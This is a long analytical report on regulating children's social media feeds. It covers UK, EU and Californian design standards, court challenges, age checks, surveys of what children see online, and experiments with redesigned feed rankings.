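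Goanta and Iamnitchi accept much of the blame and defend strict conditions for such sensitive data. They advise others to treat an application as a legal procedure and to involve their university's lawyers and security staff from the start. This approach favours large universities. Researchers also often need data to win a grant and a grant to pay for the application.

The conditions also require researchers to show that they need specific data, but, as *Puppets or partners?* (2026) points out, they may not know enough about what a platform holds to say what they need. The 2025 rules should help by requiring platforms to publish inventories of their data, but they do not settle which kinds of data a platform has to provide.

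A Commission official said that by 20 May 2026 researchers had filed almost 50 requests for private data, but none had yet received any data (Brandstätter, 2026, *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review*). The official added that the process was improving. On 19 May, the Commission and national regulators had met the platforms to help advance the first requests.

Private data could fill the largest gap in the hypothetical dieting test by showing whether the test account's feed was rare or similar to what 200,000 teenagers saw. Researchers could ask TikTok for an anonymous count of users aged 13 to 17 whose feeds had more than 3 dieting videos in any 20. A hired auditor could make the same count if EU rules required it. To learn how those videos affected the teenagers, researchers would still have to ask them or run an experiment that gave some of them a different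 feed.

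## What do design standards for children require of a feed?

Researchers can count the dieting videos a feed shows to a test account, but they can't tell from the count alone how many are too many. A design standard can set such a limit before anyone builds the product. American rules, for example, require the bars of a baby's cot to be no more than about 6 centimetres apart, because a baby's body can slip through a wider gap and leave the head trapped. The manufacturer does not have to estimate how likely that is, and an inspector can check the cot with a ruler.

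A risk assessment leaves more for the company to decide than a fixed rule does. That makes sense for products that differ a lot, but outsiders struggle to dispute a rating such as TikTok's "medium". A fixed rule is easier to enforce but may fit some products badly. The main standards for children's feeds fix some default settings and leave the rest as broad goals. None of them has a rule for rabbit holes equivalent to the cot rule, such as a maximum number of videos in a row on one theme.

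### British and European standards

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, wrote the Children's Code, which took effect in September 2020. It covers online services that children are likely to use, including those meant only for adults, as the ICO's *Children’s code research* explains. The ICO's *Age appropriate design* sets out 15 standards, of which four matter most for feeds:

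- **Best interests:** companies must treat the child's best interests as a primary consideration when they design a service.
- **Detrimental use of data:** they must not use children's data in ways shown to harm their well-being.
- **Profiling:** they must switch it off by default unless they have a compelling reason not to. They may profile a child only if they protect the child from harmful effects, such as "being fed content that is detrimental to their health or wellbeing".
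- **Nudge techniques:** they must not steer children into giving up more data or weakening their privacy settings.

Ranking videos by what a child has watched is a form of profiling. Taken literally, the Code would therefore require a platform to start the 14-year-old in the invented example on a feed that ignores which videos she lingers on. But the platform could argue that she came for a personalised feed, and the ICO would have to decide whether that reason is compelling. The nudge standard covers only privacy, so it does not stop an app from sending her a notification at midnight.

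The Online Safety Act's codes for children, in force since July 2025, start from types of content. Personalised recommendations are the main way children come across harmful content online, according to SCL's *Ofcom publishes final guidance on protecting children under Online Safety Act 2023*. Ofcom's *Protection of Children Code of Practice for user-to-user services* has three measures for recommender systems:

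- Feeds should leave out anything that may be pornography or may encourage suicide, self-harm or eating disorders.
- They should leave out other content that may harm children, such as violent videos and dangerous stunts, or make it much less prominent.
- On large services with several of these risks, children should be able to reject a video. The feed should not show them that video again, and should become less likely to show them similar ones.

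If the available information suggests that a video might encourage self-harm, the feed should leave it out unless a moderator clears it, even if the video breaks no rules. Figueiredo (2025) reports in *Online platforms can expect focus on algorithms under UK child safety codes* that a senior Ofcom official called this approach "precautionary". However, the code does not require any particular technology for spotting such videos, so a company that knows little about its videos has less information to filter on.

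The Act's main duties to keep harmful content from children seem to exclude videos that do harm only through repetition, because those duties apply only if the harm comes from "the nature of the content (rather than the fact of its dissemination)". The Act's risk assessments may also miss these videos.

In the EU, Article 28 of the DSA requires platforms that minors can use to take "appropriate and proportionate" measures to keep them safe and protect their privacy. It also bans advertisements based on profiling when a platform is reasonably certain that the viewer is a minor, as the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) explains. Because "appropriate" is vague, the Commission issued guidelines in July 2025 that address risks such as harmful content and addictive behaviour (European Commission, *Commission publishes guidelines on the protection of minors*, 2025).

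CADE's *EU Commission issues guidelines to strengthen online protection for minors* notes that the guidelines pay special attention to recommender systems. They advise platforms to give more weight to what children say they want than to what they linger on, to keep children out of rabbit holes, and to switch off autoplay by default. The guidelines address the problem of the 14-year-old's feed more closely than Ofcom's code does, but they don't give a number that defines a rabbit hole.

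Platforms do not have to follow the European Commission's guidelines, but the Commission uses them as its benchmark for Article 28, according to the National Law Review's *European Commission Issues Guidelines on the Protection of Minors* (2025). Ofcom's code has a firmer legal status, because a company that follows it counts as complying with the law. Most small companies are exempt from the EU guidelines. But a platform cannot avoid the guidelines by banning minors in its terms of service if it still lets them in, as the 5Rights Foundation's *Analysis of the Guidelines to Article 28.1 of the Digital Services Act* (2025) points out.

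The DSA also requires very large platforms to offer a feed without profiling, but only as an option, whereas the Children's Code makes it the default. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, advises in its *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026) that platforms should present both feeds equally. They should also stop collecting data to profile a user who has chosen the feed without profiling.

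IEEE 2089, a voluntary standard from an international association of engineers, describes a process in which developers find out whether children use their service, consider the children's ages and rights, and document their decisions. A company could follow every step and still optimize its feed for watch time.

The table compares these standards with AB 1709, a California law that takes effect in January 2027.

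| Standard | What it asks of a feed | Default for a child | Proof the company needs | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Children's Code (UK) | Profile children only with protection from harmful content | Profiling off, unless there is a compelling reason | A data protection impact assessment | £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for breaking data protection law |
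| Ofcom's code (UK) | Keep out the most harmful content and reduce the rest | Filters on for anyone who has not passed a reliable age check | A record of any other measures it uses instead | £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher |
| Article 28 guidelines (EU) | Rely more on stated preferences; avoid rabbit holes | Autoplay off | Reasons why its measures are appropriate and proportionate | 6% of worldwide turnover, for breaking Article 28 |
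| IEEE 2089 | Nothing specific | None | Records of the design process | None |
| AB 1709 (California) | No personalised feed or autoplay for under-16s | Both off | An age check before it offers either feature | $50,000 per child |

### American laws

California's Age-Appropriate Design Code Act of 2022 limits profiling much as the British code does, and it also relies on children's "best interests". Vermont and Nebraska passed design codes in 2025.

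Other state laws deal with "addictive feeds". California's SB 976, passed in 2024, forbids platforms from showing one to anyone under 18 without a parent's consent. Its definition covers almost any feed that uses information about the user to choose posts by other people, and does not mention addiction. A personalised feed would count as addictive even if it strictly capped dieting videos, but a list of the latest posts from 50 dieting accounts that a girl had asked to follow probably would not. New York's SAFE for Kids Act, also from 2024, takes much the same approach, but its main duties start only 180 days after the state's attorney general completes the detailed rules.

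AB 1709, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 10 September 2026, is stricter for younger children. It bans personalised feeds and autoplay for under-16s, and the state's attorney general can add other features to the list. *California fines platforms up to $50,000 per child served addictive feeds* (Rijo, 2026) reports penalties of up to $50,000 per child for a knowing violation and $25,000 for a negligent one. A platform that knowingly broke the law for 100,000 children could owe up to $5 billion, although a court would consider its size and any efforts to comply.

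Companies have challenged all three Californian laws, either directly or through NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Google and Meta.

| Law | Position in the courts in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Design code (2022) | An appeals court has blocked the duty to assess risks and the limits on profiling and manipulative design. In March 2026 it lifted the block on age estimation. California has since amended the code. |
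| SB 976 (2024) | Courts have blocked the rules on like counts and notifications, but have refused to block the feed rules. Google, Meta and TikTok have appealed. |
| AB 1709 (2026) | Meta, Google and TikTok sued on 4 November. |

Even the parts of the design code that survived may have little effect for now. Earlier in the case, California agreed not to enforce the code for a time, and the law firm Holland & Knight (2026) thinks it could remain unenforceable for a while longer.

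### Is ranking a form of speech?

The First Amendment protects a newspaper's choice of articles, and the platforms argue that it protects a feed's choice of videos too. They rely on *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), in which the Supreme Court treated a platform's moderation decisions as protected expression. If ranking is also speech, a state must justify restricting it. Courts are strictest with laws that depend on what the speech is about, and require the state to show that it has a compelling aim and no less restrictive way to achieve it.

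Supporters say the laws regulate conduct, namely the design of a product. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group that advised on AB 1709, argues that "design features that manipulate kids are the problem".

Edward Davila, a federal judge in California, largely accepted this argument in August 2026 when he refused to block SB 976's feed rules. He called a personalised feed "merely a mirror that reflects back to users their own perceived interests" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Judge won't block California's addictive-feeds law*). In his view, a platform makes a value judgement when it bans self-harm videos, but not when it recommends cat videos because a model predicts the user will watch them.

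Davila's distinction works for a feed that ranks only by predicted engagement, but real feeds also reflect the platform's judgement about content. TikTok spaces out videos on themes such as extreme dieting because it thinks too many in a row could be harmful. By Davila's reasoning, that part of the feed may well be speech, yet SB 976 covers the whole feed.

The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, has been more cautious. In *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* (2025), the court said that some ranking algorithms may be expressive, depending on the facts. NetChoice wanted the feed rules blocked for everyone, so it had to show that their unconstitutional uses substantially outweighed the legitimate ones, and the judges found that it had not provided enough evidence. They blocked a rule that hid like counts from minors, because it restricted particular content and California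 had less restrictive options. They left in place a rule that makes minors' accounts private by default.

The Ninth Circuit only declined to block most of SB 976 at an early stage of the case. Johnson (2026), in *The Ninth Circuit Provides a Potential Roadmap for Future Child Safety Laws*, overstates this by writing that the court "upheld" the law. Johnson advises Common Sense Media, which supports such laws.

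Trial judges elsewhere have been more sympathetic to the platforms. *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* (2026), the Ninth Circuit's March ruling on California's design code, cites decisions from six other states, including Texas and Ohio. The judges there found that laws aimed at social media depended on content because they treated social posts differently from, say, news or shopping. The Ninth Circuit considered those cases different because California's code covers any online business that children are likely to use.

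Judges also objected to two other parts of the design code. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit blocked its requirement that companies assess and reduce the risk of children seeing harmful material, which NetChoice said would turn them into "roving censors". In 2026 the judges found the limits on profiling and manipulative design too vague. They asked whether harm to a child's "well-being" would include lost sleep, distraction or hurt feelings. A family court can study one child's life to decide what is in that child's best interests, but a platform would have to decide this for millions of children at once.

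EPIC argues that Vermont and Nebraska avoided this problem by leaving out the vague terms. Neither state is in the Ninth Circuit, so judges there do not have to follow its rulings in any case.

The rulings push American lawmakers towards broad rules. A cap on body-image videos would depend on what the videos are about, so courts would probably apply their strictest test to it. A ban on all personalised feeds would restrict much more, but it has a better chance in court because it treats videos about dieting and football alike. British and European regulators have more freedom to target harmful material directly.

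### Age checks

A platform can't give children a different feed unless it has some idea which users are children. Under Ofcom's code, services that allow the most harmful content and might recommend it to children should use "highly effective" age checks. From January 2027, SB 976 requires platforms to treat every user as a minor unless they have "reasonably determined" otherwise.

AB 1709 relies on a separate California law on age checks. According to MediaPost's *Newsom Signs California Age 'Assurance' Law*, that law requires app stores and operating system makers to ask users their age and pass an age bracket to apps. The bracket reveals little about a user, but a child who sets up her own phone can lie about her age.

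Stricter age checks also misclassify some users. Suppose a platform has 1 million users under 16 and 9 million older ones, and its check is right 95% of the time for both groups. It would give 50,000 children the adult feed and 450,000 older people the children's feed. The platform could reduce these errors by asking for identity documents or face scans, but protecting children's privacy would then involve collecting sensitive data from millions of people.

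The EDPB wants platforms to avoid age checks that reveal exactly who someone is, and says that Article 28 alone does not justify storing users' ages permanently. California's design code lets a company skip age estimation if it gives everyone the privacy protections meant for children. This would work well for a setting such as autoplay, which adults can easily turn back on, but badly for a ban on personalised feeds, because adults would lose theirs too.

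### Children's right to find things

Children have free speech rights. Mackey (2026), in *California's "Addictive Feeds" Law Violates Teens' First Amendment Rights*, argues that recommended posts are other people's speech, which teenagers are entitled to receive. Mackey works for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that filed a brief against SB 976. The objection is strongest for teenagers who don't yet know what to search for. A gay 15-year-old might find others like him through a recommendation, but under SB 976 he would need permission from a parent, whom he may be very reluctant to ask.

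EPIC replies that a ban on manipulative features leaves children free to use the service. Under AB 1709, they can still have accounts, search for videos and exchange private messages. But a platform that does not want to build a version without the manipulative features can instead delete the accounts of under-16s, who would then lose private messaging as well as recommendations.

Platforms could preserve some discovery by showing all 14-year-olds the same varied selection of videos. The law appears to permit this, because it allows a feed to take into account that a user is a minor. The selection would suit each child less than a personalised feed would, but it could include subjects the child would never have searched for, and it would not narrow in response to what any one child lingers on.

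### Rules that go out of date

A ban on autoplay will achieve little if platforms invent another feature with the same effect. The Children's Code avoids this problem by using what the European Audiovisual Observatory calls "technology-neutral design principles". But the Ninth Circuit found principles of that kind too vague in California's version of the code.

Lawmakers can instead write specific rules and let an official or regulator update them. California's attorney general can extend AB 1709 to new features, and Ofcom revises its code over time, as DSIT's *Draft amendments to the Protection of Children Code of Practice* shows. Updates will usually come later than the features they cover, which is a reason to combine specific rules with a broader duty to assess risks, where the courts allow one.

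### What outsiders can check

Researchers with test accounts can check some requirements almost as easily as an inspector measures a cot, while others rest mainly on judgement.

| Requirement | A test from outside | What still needs judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Autoplay off by default | Open a new child's account and let a video finish | Almost nothing |
| Profiling off by default | Linger on dieting videos on some accounts and football on others, then compare their feeds | Whether the company has a compelling reason to profile |
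| No self-harm content in the feed | Record the feeds of many child accounts and label the videos | Which videos encourage self-harm |
| Fewer videos like those a child rejects | Reject dieting videos on half of a set of matching accounts, then compare the two halves | Which videos are similar, and how big a drop is enough |
| The child's best interests come first | None | Nearly everything |

Researchers would have to make sure the platform treats the test accounts as children's in any of these tests. This should be easy under Ofcom's code, since the feed rules protect everyone who has not passed an age check. In California, however, researchers may need phones registered to children.

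## Have the children's standards changed products and made children safer?

Technology companies have announced well over a hundred changes to protect children since the Children's Code took effect. There is less evidence that the changes work as described. British surveys have so far found little difference in how many children come across harmful content, and no study appears to have linked any of the standards to children's health.

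### Counting announcements

Mootz and Blocker (2024), in *UK Age-Appropriate Design Code Impact Assessment*, counted 91 changes on YouTube, TikTok, Snapchat, Instagram, Google Search and Amazon's marketplace. Their team at Children and Screens, an American research institute, read the companies' press releases from May 2018 to September 2023 and logged each change that affected young users in the UK and brought a service closer to the Code. The team left out trials that the companies had clearly dropped, and tried to count each change separately when one press release announced several.

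Mootz and Blocker attribute all 91 changes to the Code, but their method can't establish that. Their count begins more than two years before the Code took effect, and they included a change if it fitted the Code, whatever the company's reason for making it.

*Impact of regulation on children's digital lives* (Wood, 2024) recorded 128 changes by Meta, Google, TikTok and Snap between 2017 and early 2024. A few came from the Children and Screens list, so the two totals overlap. Nearly half of the changes (63) were defaults, such as private accounts, which protect children without their having to do anything. Another 37 were tools that a child or parent has to switch on, 21 provided information, and seven offered support, such as ways to report a problem.

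The timing suggests the law influenced these changes. Companies had until September 2021 to prepare for the Code, and they announced 42 changes that year, more than in any other year of the study. These included 25 new defaults, most of them in the summer and early autumn. But only five of the announcements Wood examined mentioned any legislation, and none of those mentioned the Code. The *Wall Street Journal* also published its tests of TikTok in 2021, so bad publicity may have contributed. Wood wrote to 50 companies asking what they had changed and why, but only eight replied.

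Neither count has a category for recommender systems, so there is no total for changes to feeds. Wood dates more of these changes to 2022 and 2023, when the EU and the UK were completing their online safety laws, than to earlier years. In November 2023, for example, YouTube said that, for teenagers, it was limiting repeated recommendations of videos on certain topics, such as those that idealise particular body weights. This resembles the theme cap in the invented example of the 14-year-old. Mootz and Blocker's list includes a TikTok feature that lets users reset their feeds.

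Wood's follow-up study recorded 108 changes on 70 platforms between 2024 and 2026, according to the 5Rights Foundation's *Impact of regulation of children’s digital lives* (2026). The 70 platforms include games and AI chatbots, so we can't tell from the new total whether the four large companies were making changes faster or slower than before. Only five platforms answered Wood's requests for information, and several large ones said they lacked the resources to respond.

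*Regulation is working. That might be the problem* (Posos Devrani, 2026) reports that tools, led by parental controls, are now the largest group of changes at the four large companies. Other platforms still mostly announce defaults, especially age checks.

Much of this research comes from supporters of the Code. Baroness Beeban Kidron conceived the Code and founded the 5Rights Foundation, a children's rights group that campaigned for it, according to Children and Screens' *UK’s Age-Appropriate Design Code Ushers in Nearly 100 Safe Digital Space Changes*. Both of Wood's studies came from a research centre that the 5Rights Foundation and the London School of Economics run jointly, and Wood was once a deputy commissioner at the ICO, which wrote the Code. These ties don't make the counts wrong, since Wood links to each announcement in the first study, and the second is quite critical. But Wood's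 conclusion that regulation is driving the changes is an interpretation, which a study with no comparison group can't confirm.

An announcement also can't show whether a feature works, how many children use it, or whether the company later withdraws it. Children and Screens acknowledges that its study did not check whether platforms did what they announced. Instagram's break reminder, which 0.4% of teenagers switched on, would count as one change, the same as making every young teenager's account private. The counts also miss changes that companies never announced, and Wood's team heard of some major ones.

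### Do the protections work as described?

The ICO's *Children's code evaluation* (2023) concluded that many companies had changed their services because of the Code. The evaluators worked for the ICO but had not helped to write the Code or put it into practice. They could assess only short-term and intermediate results, such as awareness, because the Code was so new. About one in five parents had heard of the Code. Half of parents helped their children get round age restrictions, which weakens any protection that depends on a child's registered age. The ICO plans a final review of its later work on the Code for 2026/27, according to its *Children's code strategy interim impact review* (2025).

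For *Teen Accounts, Broken Promises* (2025), Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director at Meta, worked with researchers at New York University and Northeastern University and with child safety groups to try 47 of Instagram's safety tools for teenagers on test accounts. They judged that 30 were ineffective or no longer existed, nine worked with limitations, and eight worked as Meta described.

Meta replied that the report misrepresented its tools, and that teenagers with the protections saw less sensitive content, received less unwanted contact and spent less time on Instagram at night. Both sides could be partly right, since a few strong defaults might reduce harm even if most of the other tools failed. The count of 47 gives a minor tool the same weight as one that stops strangers from messaging a child. The tests also didn't measure how often real teenagers run into each failure. Outsiders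 would need Meta's data to check its claim.

A protection may also work as designed and still leave a gap. On 24 July 2026 the European Commission issued a preliminary finding about TikTok accounts that minors choose to make public. Anyone, even without a TikTok account, may be able to see what these minors post, and TikTok can recommend videos by 16- and 17-year-olds to any user. *Commission preliminary finds TikTok in breach of Digital Services Act* (2026) proposes that minors' videos should be visible by default only to people they have accepted. Older teenagers could choose to share their videos more widely within TikTok, but TikTok should stop recommending minors' videos in its main feed.

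The Commission said that TikTok had exposed children to cyberbullying, unwanted contact and predatory behaviour (Associated Press, *EU finds TikTok violates digital rule book*, 2026). The danger here comes from the feed showing a child to strangers, so researchers who only record what child accounts see would miss it. Mootz and Blocker's count includes TikTok's decision to make young teenagers' accounts private by default, but that default does not help a child who switches to a public account. TikTok said it would review the findings and work constructively with the regulator (Foo, *EU*, 2026).

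Age checks are now common. Ofcom's *Report on the use of age assurance* counts more than 69 million of them on 32 services in the second half of 2025. The services include pornography and dating sites, so many of the people checked must have been adults. Ofcom describes its findings as early.

Survey estimates of how many children get past age checks vary widely. In Ofcom's *Children's Online Experiences* (2026), 5% of children said they had done so. Posos Devrani cites a survey by Internet Matters, a British online safety organisation, in which about a third said they had. The questions probably differed. Either way, many children use services they are too young for. Ofcom also found that 45% of 8- to 12-year-olds used TikTok, which has a minimum age of 13.

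Evidence on the tools that children use themselves is mixed. After the UK's new duties began in July 2025, 27% of children who reported harmful content heard that the platform would look into it, up from 13% before. But platforms removed less of what children reported, according to the Lisbon Council's *Outcomes of Reporting Harmful Content Among 11-17-Year-Olds*, which calls this a shift to "process over outcome". These figures are uncertain because only 12% of the children who had seen harmful content reported it, which was roughly 140 children in the later survey.

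Ofcom's *Children's Online Insights Panel* (2026) is a year-long study of 18 children who were especially active online. Two 12-year-olds said that TikTok's "not interested" button had reduced upsetting videos in their feeds, including more extreme "sad girl" ones. Two children's impressions can't rule out the EU investigators' finding that the button's effect wears off. Other children in the study found ways round their screen-time limits.

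### What children report seeing

Ofcom's tracking survey is the best evidence on whether children's exposure to harmful content has fallen. A research company surveyed children in March and April 2025, before the new duties began, and again between 18 November and 21 December. It recruited them through parents on online survey panels. The results below come from 1,396 children aged 11 to 17 in the first survey and 1,625 in the second.

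The researchers showed the children a list of 18 to 20 kinds of harmful content and asked which they had "seen or heard" online in the previous four weeks. They also asked whether the children had come across anything inappropriate that made them feel upset, scared or uncomfortable.

| What children reported in a four-week period | Before July 2025 | After July 2025 | Statistically significant? |
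|---|---|---|---|
| Any harmful content on the list | 70% | 73% | No |
| The most harmful kinds (pornography, suicide, self-harm, eating disorders) | 30% | 31% | No |
| Bullying content | 58% | 62% | Yes |
| Something inappropriate that upset or scared them or made them uncomfortable | 29% | 24% | Yes |

According to Ofcom's *Children's Online Safety Tracker (COST) Wave 2*, a result near 70% has to change by more than 3.5 percentage points to be statistically significant. Measured exposure rose from 70% to 73%, so the true change could plausibly be anything from a fall of half a point to a rise of 6.5 points. The survey can't establish that exposure rose, but it makes a large fall very unlikely.

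The drop in upsetting content is more encouraging. Ofcom suggests that children may be seeing less of the worst material, but warns that they may not accurately remember what they saw or how they felt. They may also have grown used to such material. In the same surveys, the share of children who were always or mostly happy that what they saw online was suitable for their age fell from 81% to 74%, which is hard to reconcile with a general improvement.

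The survey also records whether a child saw a kind of content, but not how often. If a platform cut the number of dieting videos it showed a girl from 40 a day to one, she would still answer yes. The headline figure could therefore stay the same even if feeds repeated such content much less, or much more. Ofcom is considering questions about repeated exposure for later surveys.

Some categories are also broad. "Eating disorder content", which 23% of children reported in the second survey, includes anything that shows someone with an eating disorder, so a video about recovery could count. In the same survey, 41% said they had seen content that shames people for their bodies, but Ofcom had not asked about this before July 2025.

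Ofcom had no comparison group of similar children whom the new duties did not cover. Exposure might have risen further without the duties. Children may also see different things in spring and winter. Some companies had probably made their changes before the first survey, and four months may have been too short for other companies to make theirs.

Among children who had seen the most harmful kinds of content, the share who had seen it on TikTok rose from 35% to 42%, while the share fell from 32% to 25% for YouTube and from 30% to 23% for Facebook. Personalised feeds accounted for 57% of cases of harmful content on TikTok and 51% on Instagram. Only 1% of children said they had come across it by searching for it.

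Ofcom asked TikTok and YouTube to explain by the end of April 2026 how they would make children's feeds safe. Neither committed to significant changes, and both said their feeds were "already safe for children", according to STV News' *Some big tech ‘still failing to take action on children’s safety’*. If two of the services children use most had changed little about their feeds, that would help explain why the survey found so little improvement.

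Later results are similar. In October 2026 Ofcom published its first statutory report on the subject, *Report on content harmful to children* (2026), which covers the first nine months of the duties. It found no significant change in the share of children who encountered harmful content, according to EconoTimes' *Ofcom Finds No Significant Change in UK Children's Exposure to Harmful Content* (2026). The headline of William's (2026) news report, *Online safety laws has so far not helped protect children in UK*, overstates the finding, since Ofcom could not measure what would have happened without the law.

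*One year of the Protection of Children Codes* (Lai, 2026) reports on an Internet Matters survey of 1,000 British children aged 9 to 17, carried out in April and May 2026. Of these children, 68% had noticed more safety measures and 52% had experienced at least one harm covered by the Online Safety Act in the past year, as 5Rights Foundation's *UK's Protection of Children Code* notes. Although Internet Matters asked about a whole year, its 52% is lower than Ofcom's 73%, probably because it asked different questions of a different age group. The difference should therefore not be read as an improvement.

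### Effects on well-being

None of these evaluations compares mental health, sleep or self-harm between children covered by a design standard and similar children who were not, so they can't show whether the standards made anyone healthier. Wider research on social media and depression doesn't show this either, because it does not test particular safeguards.

Comparing the UK with other countries would be difficult. The ICO found that some large platforms had often applied their changes outside the UK too, which is good for children elsewhere but leaves researchers without an unaffected country for comparison.

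Design rules that depend on age may offer a better opportunity to measure how a specific rule affects health. TikTok stops sending notifications to 13- to 15-year-olds at 9 p.m. and to 16- and 17-year-olds at 10 p.m., according to Mootz and Blocker. Researchers could compare the sleep of children just under 16 with that of children just over 16, who are otherwise very similar. Many children register with a false age, so the researchers would need TikTok's records of who received which setting. The comparison would measure only the effect of an extra hour without notifications.

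### Can more changes mean weaker protection?

Posos Devrani argues that current rules reward companies for reporting changes rather than for proving that children are safer. Companies have little legal reason to go beyond Ofcom's code, since following it counts as complying with the law. Posos Devrani wants to remove that protection, and sees the large companies' shift towards parental controls as a warning sign, because parents have to find, understand and switch on these tools.

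The shift is worrying, but it does not show that children have lost protection, because the counts cover only new changes. A company that made young teenagers' accounts private in 2021 can't announce the same change again in 2025. Posos Devrani acknowledges that the large companies may already have introduced most of their defaults. To find out whether protection has weakened, researchers would have to list the safeguards in force on each service and test them every year.

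The count can also rise when platforms exclude children. Wood treats age checks as a default protection, so the total would go up whether a platform used one to shut out every 14-year-old or made its feed safer for them. Wood warns against using age checks simply to block access, because children benefit from exploring online. Large platforms have a strong reason to keep young users. A Harvard-led study that Wood cites estimates that six of them earned nearly $11 billion from advertising to American under-18s in 2022. But smaller services with few young users may decide it is cheaper to turn them away.

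Supporters of the codes accept much of this criticism. The 5Rights Foundation says progress is uneven and Ofcom's code should be "a floor for children's safety, not a ceiling". It argues that the remedy is stronger enforcement. Its executive director, Leanda Barrington-Leach, says in *Regulation is making digital spaces safer for children* that the law has "limited impact without robust enforcement". The foundation also argues that services will still need safe designs even if the UK bans social media for under-16s, because some children will always be online.

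The case for enforcement is strongest where a regulator has already identified a problem and companies refuse to act, as TikTok and YouTube did over their feeds. But a regulator could also enforce a measure that does not work. Wood's second study therefore recommends independent testing and certification. It also recommends that Ofcom approve the risk assessments for high-risk features before children can use them. Testers could start by using test accounts to check whether YouTube's 2023 limit on repeated body-weight videos works.

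## Do safer feed designs reduce harm when they are tested?

A company can follow a design standard exactly without helping anyone, because the change it makes may not work. Researchers have tested several kinds of change in experiments, and some redesigned feeds altered what people saw or how long they stayed. There is much less evidence that they made anyone healthier, partly because most trials studied adults and measured political hostility or time spent. In one trial, a filter for abusive posts left users more anxious and depressed.

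TikTok ran the experiment closest to the invented example of the 14-year-old when it withheld its safeguard against repetitive videos from one in ten American users. Outsiders know about the experiment only from a confidential document, so most of the public evidence comes from academics.

### Changing the order of posts

Academics can't edit a platform's ranking code, but they can use a browser extension to reorder the posts the platform has selected before a volunteer sees them. This method doesn't work in phone apps.

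*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) used this method on X for ten days with 1,256 Americans. *Science* published the trial in 2025. An AI model checked political posts for eight signs of hostility, such as contempt for the other party or support for political violence, and counted a post as hostile if it showed at least four. After three days with the ordinary feed, the extension moved hostile posts far down the feed for some participants and added more of them for others. Each group had its own control group.

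Participants who saw fewer hostile posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party on a scale from 0 to 100 (plausible range 0.2 to 4.1), while those who saw more felt 2.5 degrees colder. Participants who saw fewer were also about 5 points less angry and 4 points less sad out of 100 while they scrolled, but a survey after the trial found no significant difference in emotions. Neither feed change measurably affected time spent, likes or reposts. About three-quarters of participants noticed no effect on their experience of X, so they probably weren't just giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

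A much larger trial found a smaller effect. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested five new ways of ranking posts, three of them chosen through a competition. The trial had 9,386 participants and changed feeds on Facebook, X and Reddit at the same time, for up to six months around the 2024 US election. On average, the new rankings reduced hostility between supporters of the two parties by 0.027 standard deviations. The average person with a new ranking was therefore less hostile than about 51% of the control group, compared with 50% if the rankings had no effect.

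That result was barely statistically significant, and it was one of ten main outcomes, so it could be due to chance. But all five rankings moved hostility in the same direction, and Piccardi and colleagues had already found something similar on X, so the effect is probably real but very small. The results were clearest for a ranking that promoted constructive posts and demoted toxic ones, and for one that added news from credible outlets.

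The new rankings had no detectable effect on well-being, knowledge of the news or support for political violence. Users reported slightly worse experiences, mainly with the ranking that added news and one that showed posts challenging political stereotypes. Daily use fell by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.2 minutes on Reddit, but rose by 0.32 minutes on X. Companies could not easily use these figures to argue that such changes would ruin their business.

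Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026) describes an eight-week trial with 2,000 Americans on Bluesky. Researchers could control the whole algorithm because the social network lets outsiders build their own feeds. A feed that ranked posts by engagement showed about 37% more moral outrage and political content than a time-ordered feed before the election, and nearly 80% more after it. A third feed, which held back toxic posts and people who post constantly, exposed users to less toxicity than the engagement feed. Its users also enjoyed Bluesky more after the election. What people posted, liked and shared did not change significantly.

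The European Commission wants TikTok to rely more on what users say they want. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, examined that idea on Twitter. Its engagement ranking amplified emotional posts that were hostile to the other political side. Ranking by users' stated preferences reduced hostile posts, but it might have shown people more of what they already agreed with. The researchers worked out what such a feed would contain but did not have anyone use it, so the study can't show how it would affect people.

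The side effects of safer feed designs can be hard to predict. *Engagement-based algorithms disrupt human social norm learning* reports four studies of simulated feeds with 7,295 people. An algorithm meant to bridge political divides reduced moralising and emotional posts, but also led people to underestimate how common some of those posts were.

### A filter that made people feel worse

*Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues, 2026) found that hiding toxic content made users' mental health worse. For six weeks, 664 people used Facebook, X and Reddit with a browser extension. For some of them, the extension hid any post or comment that software predicted at least a third of readers would call toxic.

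Among people with the filter, symptoms of anxiety and depression rose by 0.15 standard deviations, and the share with at least moderate symptoms rose by 12 percentage points. For part of the control group, the extension hid a similar number of posts at random. This had no effect on mental health, so people with the filter were not simply reacting to having fewer posts. The difference remained 12 weeks after the trial began.

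The most likely explanation is loneliness, which rose by 0.34 standard deviations. Many of the political posts the filter hid came from the user's own side, and the filter harmed people more if their feeds contained more posts from their peers. It had almost no effect on people who mainly used Reddit, which is organized around topics rather than friends.

This is a single, fairly small trial with a surprising result, so other researchers should repeat it before any company acts on it. Stray and colleagues also demoted toxic posts in one of their five rankings and found no effect on well-being from the five combined. Children may also react differently from adults, because a bullied child is the target of the abuse and not a bystander reading a quarrel between strangers. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues suggest that platforms could moderate posts from peers more lightly than posts from influencers,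 but that could be dangerous for children, whose bullies are often classmates. Even so, the trial shows that a company can reduce exposure to harmful content without improving users' health, so it should measure both.

### Removing personalised ranking

Some of the new American laws would take personalised feeds away from children. The best-known test of removing these feeds took place on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) worked with Meta to give randomly chosen volunteers a time-ordered feed for three months. These users spent much less time on the platforms. They saw less uncivil content on Facebook, but more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources on both platforms. Their political attitudes and knowledge did not change significantly.

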